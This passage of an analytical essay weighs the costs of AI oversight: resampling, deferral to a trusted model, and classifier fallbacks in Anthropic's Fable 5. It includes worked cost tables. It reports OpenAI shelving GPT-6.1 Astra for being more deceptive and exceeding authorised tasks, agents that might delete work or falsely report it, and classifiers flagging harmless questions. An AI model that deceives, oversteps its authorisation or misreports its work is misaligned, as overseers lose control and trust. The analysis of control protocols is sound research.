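| Time to deployment | Getting errors low enough for release | The same, but a good fallback makes false alarms more tolerable |
| Running | Checks and extra draws | Checks, the trusted model's work and rereading the conversation |

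Customers have to do some of the development work. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that no account-wide setting turns on Fable 5's fallback. Each request has to include it, and features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave it out. When Fable 5 launched, developers who used it through Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry also had to run the fallback in their own software.

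Development costs matter less to a large provider. A check that costs $1 million to build adds one cent per task over 100 million tasks, but $10 per task over 100,000.

### Cost per completed task

Leike proposes measuring the performance tax by the extra computation needed to restore the lost performance. If a safer model matches the original only when it generates two answers and the better one is used, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent. By the method of the first example it should be 30 per cent, because only three of the four answers are extra.

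This conversion suits resampling, which already takes the form of extra draws. It can break down for deferral. If the trusted model cannot solve a task in any number of attempts, no amount of computation restores the loss. Cost per completed task still works in that case:

cost per completed task = (running cost per task + development cost ÷ number of tasks) ÷ share of tasks completed

The running cost here includes the untrusted model's own work. Anthropic used the same idea to defend the price of Fable 5, which was double that of its Opus models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company's Dianne Penn said that better performance gives customers a "lower overall cost per task". At twice the price per token, that is true only if Fable 5 uses fewer than half as many tokens per completed task as the Opus models.

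In the earlier example, the untrusted model solves 80 per cent of tasks, the trusted model solves 50 per cent, and the check flags 5 per cent of tasks, all of them typical. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with the untrusted model and 20 cents with the trusted one, and a check costs 5 cents. Suppose also that each redraw is as likely to pass as the first draw, and that development costs are small enough to ignore. The last column adds $20 for a person to finish each task the system fails.

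| Arrangement | Running cost per task | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task | Cost per task if a person finishes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted model, unchecked | $1.00 | 80% | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| Redraw flagged tasks | $1.11 | 80% | $1.38 | $5.11 |
| Defer flagged tasks | $1.06 | 78.5% | $1.35 | $5.36 |
| Trusted model alone | $0.20 | 50% | $0.40 | $10.20 |

Deferral raises the cost per completed task by 8 per cent, with about 6 points coming from higher running costs and 2 from lost performance. Redrawing raises it by 10.5 per cent, all from higher running costs. The trusted model alone seems far cheaper than either only because this measure ignores the half of the tasks it fails.

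Once a person has to finish the failed tasks, redrawing becomes cheaper than deferral. It adds 2 per cent to the total cost, while deferral adds 7 per cent. In this example, redrawing is cheaper whenever finishing a failed task costs more than about $3. Operators with valuable tasks therefore have a reason to try a redraw first, provided false alarms don't persist from one draw to the next.

Anthropic has published a comparison that comes close to directly measuring how much safeguards reduce performance. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same trained model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. According to the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's table shows that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, and Anthropic attributes the gap in a footnote to the cybersecurity safeguards. Vals AI measured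 about 85 per cent for Fable on its version of this test, counting fallback answers. If Anthropic's score was similar, the safeguards raised the cost per completed task by about 6 per cent, not counting the cost of running them. The loss on most other work is probably smaller, because command-line tasks set off cybersecurity classifiers unusually often.

### What makes each tax grow or shrink

Christiano suggested a demanding standard for competitiveness, in which the share of resources that goes to alignment research and running overhead should fall towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers has fallen to roughly 1 per cent, which suggests that checks may be able to meet this standard.

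At a given flag rate, redrawing adds the same proportion of extra draws however large the model is. If the check flags 5 per cent of draws, redrawing adds about 5 per cent to the total. This overhead falls only if the flag rate falls, which requires a more accurate check, a more lenient threshold or a model that proposes fewer suspicious actions.

With deferral, the performance tax depends on the gap between the two models:

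tasks lost = share flagged × (untrusted model's success rate − trusted model's success rate)

In the worked example, the loss is 5 per cent of 30 points, or 1.5 points. If a new untrusted model solves 95 per cent of the tasks and the trusted model stays the same, the loss rises to 2.25 points. To keep it at 1.5, the operator would have to cut the flag rate from 5 to 3.3 per cent. But a more capable untrusted model could also do more damage, which would justify flagging more actions.

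The gap can also shrink. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Opus 5, the newer fallback model, as cheaper to run than Fable and better at many tasks. Falling back to Opus 5 for one of those tasks might not reduce usefulness, but a gap remains in biology, where the fallbacks occur.

For an operator worried about a model's own intentions, the usefulness lost to oversight depends on how quickly evidence of trustworthiness catches up with ability. If the best trusted model stays one generation behind the newest model, the loss may stay roughly steady. If operators can trust only models too weak to plan serious harm, the gap in ability between trusted and new models will widen with each generation, and deferring to a trusted model will become more and more like taking no action.

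Leike thinks that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use models through an API can switch easily. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He notes that the products differed in other ways, so the example is weak evidence that the safeguards reduced adoption.

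A company with a lead can accept more overhead from oversight and still compete. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 is roughly 25 per cent cheaper than Fable 5 for typical workloads. The two releases were 12 weeks apart. If prices kept falling at that pace, an 8 per cent overhead would cancel out about three weeks of price reductions. One price cut doesn't establish a pace, though, and the company would have to keep its lead for as long as it used the oversight.

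Leike expects performance taxes to matter less when AI systems do alignment research, because the results can be shared and the systems don't compete for customers. If this research cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 per cent tax would raise that to only 11 per cent, so a laboratory could afford ten extra draws for every action. Delay would still matter, because alignment research that fell behind the models' abilities might come too late, so the laboratory would have reason to make the extra draws in parallel, even though this takes more computation.

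### Choosing a baseline

The tax in these calculations is positive because they compare supervision with letting the untrusted model work unchecked. If the operator would never have released that model unchecked, the realistic alternative is to release nothing new, and supervision may be a gain.

Anthropic says that in April 2026 it judged Mythos too capable at hacking for general release, and that less than three months later it released Fable 5, a model with similar abilities, with safeguards in place. Bricken and colleagues present the fallback on biology and cybersecurity as a way to bring the model's abilities to customers "faster in all other areas". In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a larger performance tax in return for a smaller time-to-deployment tax.

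That exchange can be worthwhile even with many false alarms. Suppose a more precise classifier would take eight weeks to build, and the cautious classifier sends 5 per cent of the work to the older model. If the new model is equally valuable for all kinds of work, launching immediately gives customers 95 per cent of its benefit during those eight weeks, while waiting gives them none. A biologist whose questions all fall back to Opus 4.8 is hardly worse off than before the launch, apart from some delay and any charge for blocked requests.

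Usefulness and harm must be measured against the same baseline, however. The fallback reduces both compared with an unchecked release. Compared with no release, it adds usefulness, along with whatever harm gets past the classifiers. Almost any safeguard would seem to have no downside if its usefulness were measured against no release and its harm against an unchecked release. Anthropic's explanation is also its own account of a decision that outsiders could not observe, and a company with much weaker safeguards could give the same explanation.

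In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Both articles draw on the same *Wall Street Journal* report.

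OpenAI thus accepted a deployment delay with no known end date. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company plans to train the base model further for later versions of GPT-6. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out.

Resampling or deferral might have addressed some of Astra's problems. Codex's reviewing model already denied most test cases of this kind of overreach. But if a new model attempts such actions twice as often and the reviewer misses the same share of them, twice as many will get through. Checking actions also doesn't correct a false report about work the agent has already done.

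Even with good supervision, GPT-6.1 would have been a gain only if it outperformed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. If a new model completes 5 per cent more work for the same money but supervising it adds 8 per cent to the cost, customers are better off with the old one. The no-release baseline is therefore the best model already available, which may be nearly as good as the new one.

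### Whether safety can pay for itself

Some alignment work has made models more useful, a result called a negative alignment tax. Leike reports that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given examples to follow. The larger model had more raw ability but had not been trained to help users. Customers may likewise pay for an agent they can leave alone without worrying that it will delete their work.

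Checks can have this effect when they replace something more burdensome. Claude Code's automated check, for example, saves time if the alternative is a person approving every command. Checks can also save money by preventing accidents. In the worked example where a person finishes the failed tasks, deferral adds 36 cents per task, so it covers its cost if it prevents one $10,000 accident in every 28,000 tasks.

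One reply is that developers can often separate the profitable part of such work from the rest. They can train a model to follow instructions without training it to refuse harmful ones, or build a check that looks only for mistakes customers would notice. Leike notes that the InstructGPT comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safeguards, which may carry an alignment tax of their own. A check that also looks for deliberate harm needs more testing and probably raises more false alarms.

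Safety work can be profitable on average even while the most dangerous systems remain easier to build than safe ones. For example, training a model on people's ratings can teach it to avoid visibly bad behaviour, which can improve sales, but this gives little assurance about harm that the raters can't recognise.

Whether oversight can compete also depends heavily on who would suffer the harm. A programmer benefits when a check saves the team's branches, and may pay for that protection. But when a classifier that stops someone else from making a biological weapon also flags a biologist's harmless question, the biologist gets a weaker answer and no noticeable benefit. Customers won't fully pay for that kind of safety, so the provider has to absorb the cost or a government has to impose it on all providers. Rai notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called in September 2026 for slower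 development and stronger safety measures. Their calls show some willingness to bear the cost, but don't oblige competitors to bear it too.

### How customers have reacted

Fable 5's early users noticed the false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, although the model later answered it normally.

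A stronger backlash met Anthropic's plan to secretly give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Critics objected that researchers could no longer test the model reliably, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Anthropic responded the day after the launch by replacing the hidden change with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Customers may still get a weaker answer, but they know which work to check or send elsewhere, whereas a hidden change would give them reason to doubt every answer.

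Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios in September that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This evidence is second-hand and includes no figures, and Perla's business benefits when customers use several models. His users may also be more sensitive to interventions than most, because they had already chosen a service that makes switching easy. Still, the complaint fits Leike's prediction about API customers, and Axios describes the interventions as a major criticism among developers.

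Anthropic has since reduced the interventions. But customers notice false alarms and rarely see misses, so they may reward a company as readily for a more lenient threshold as for a better check.
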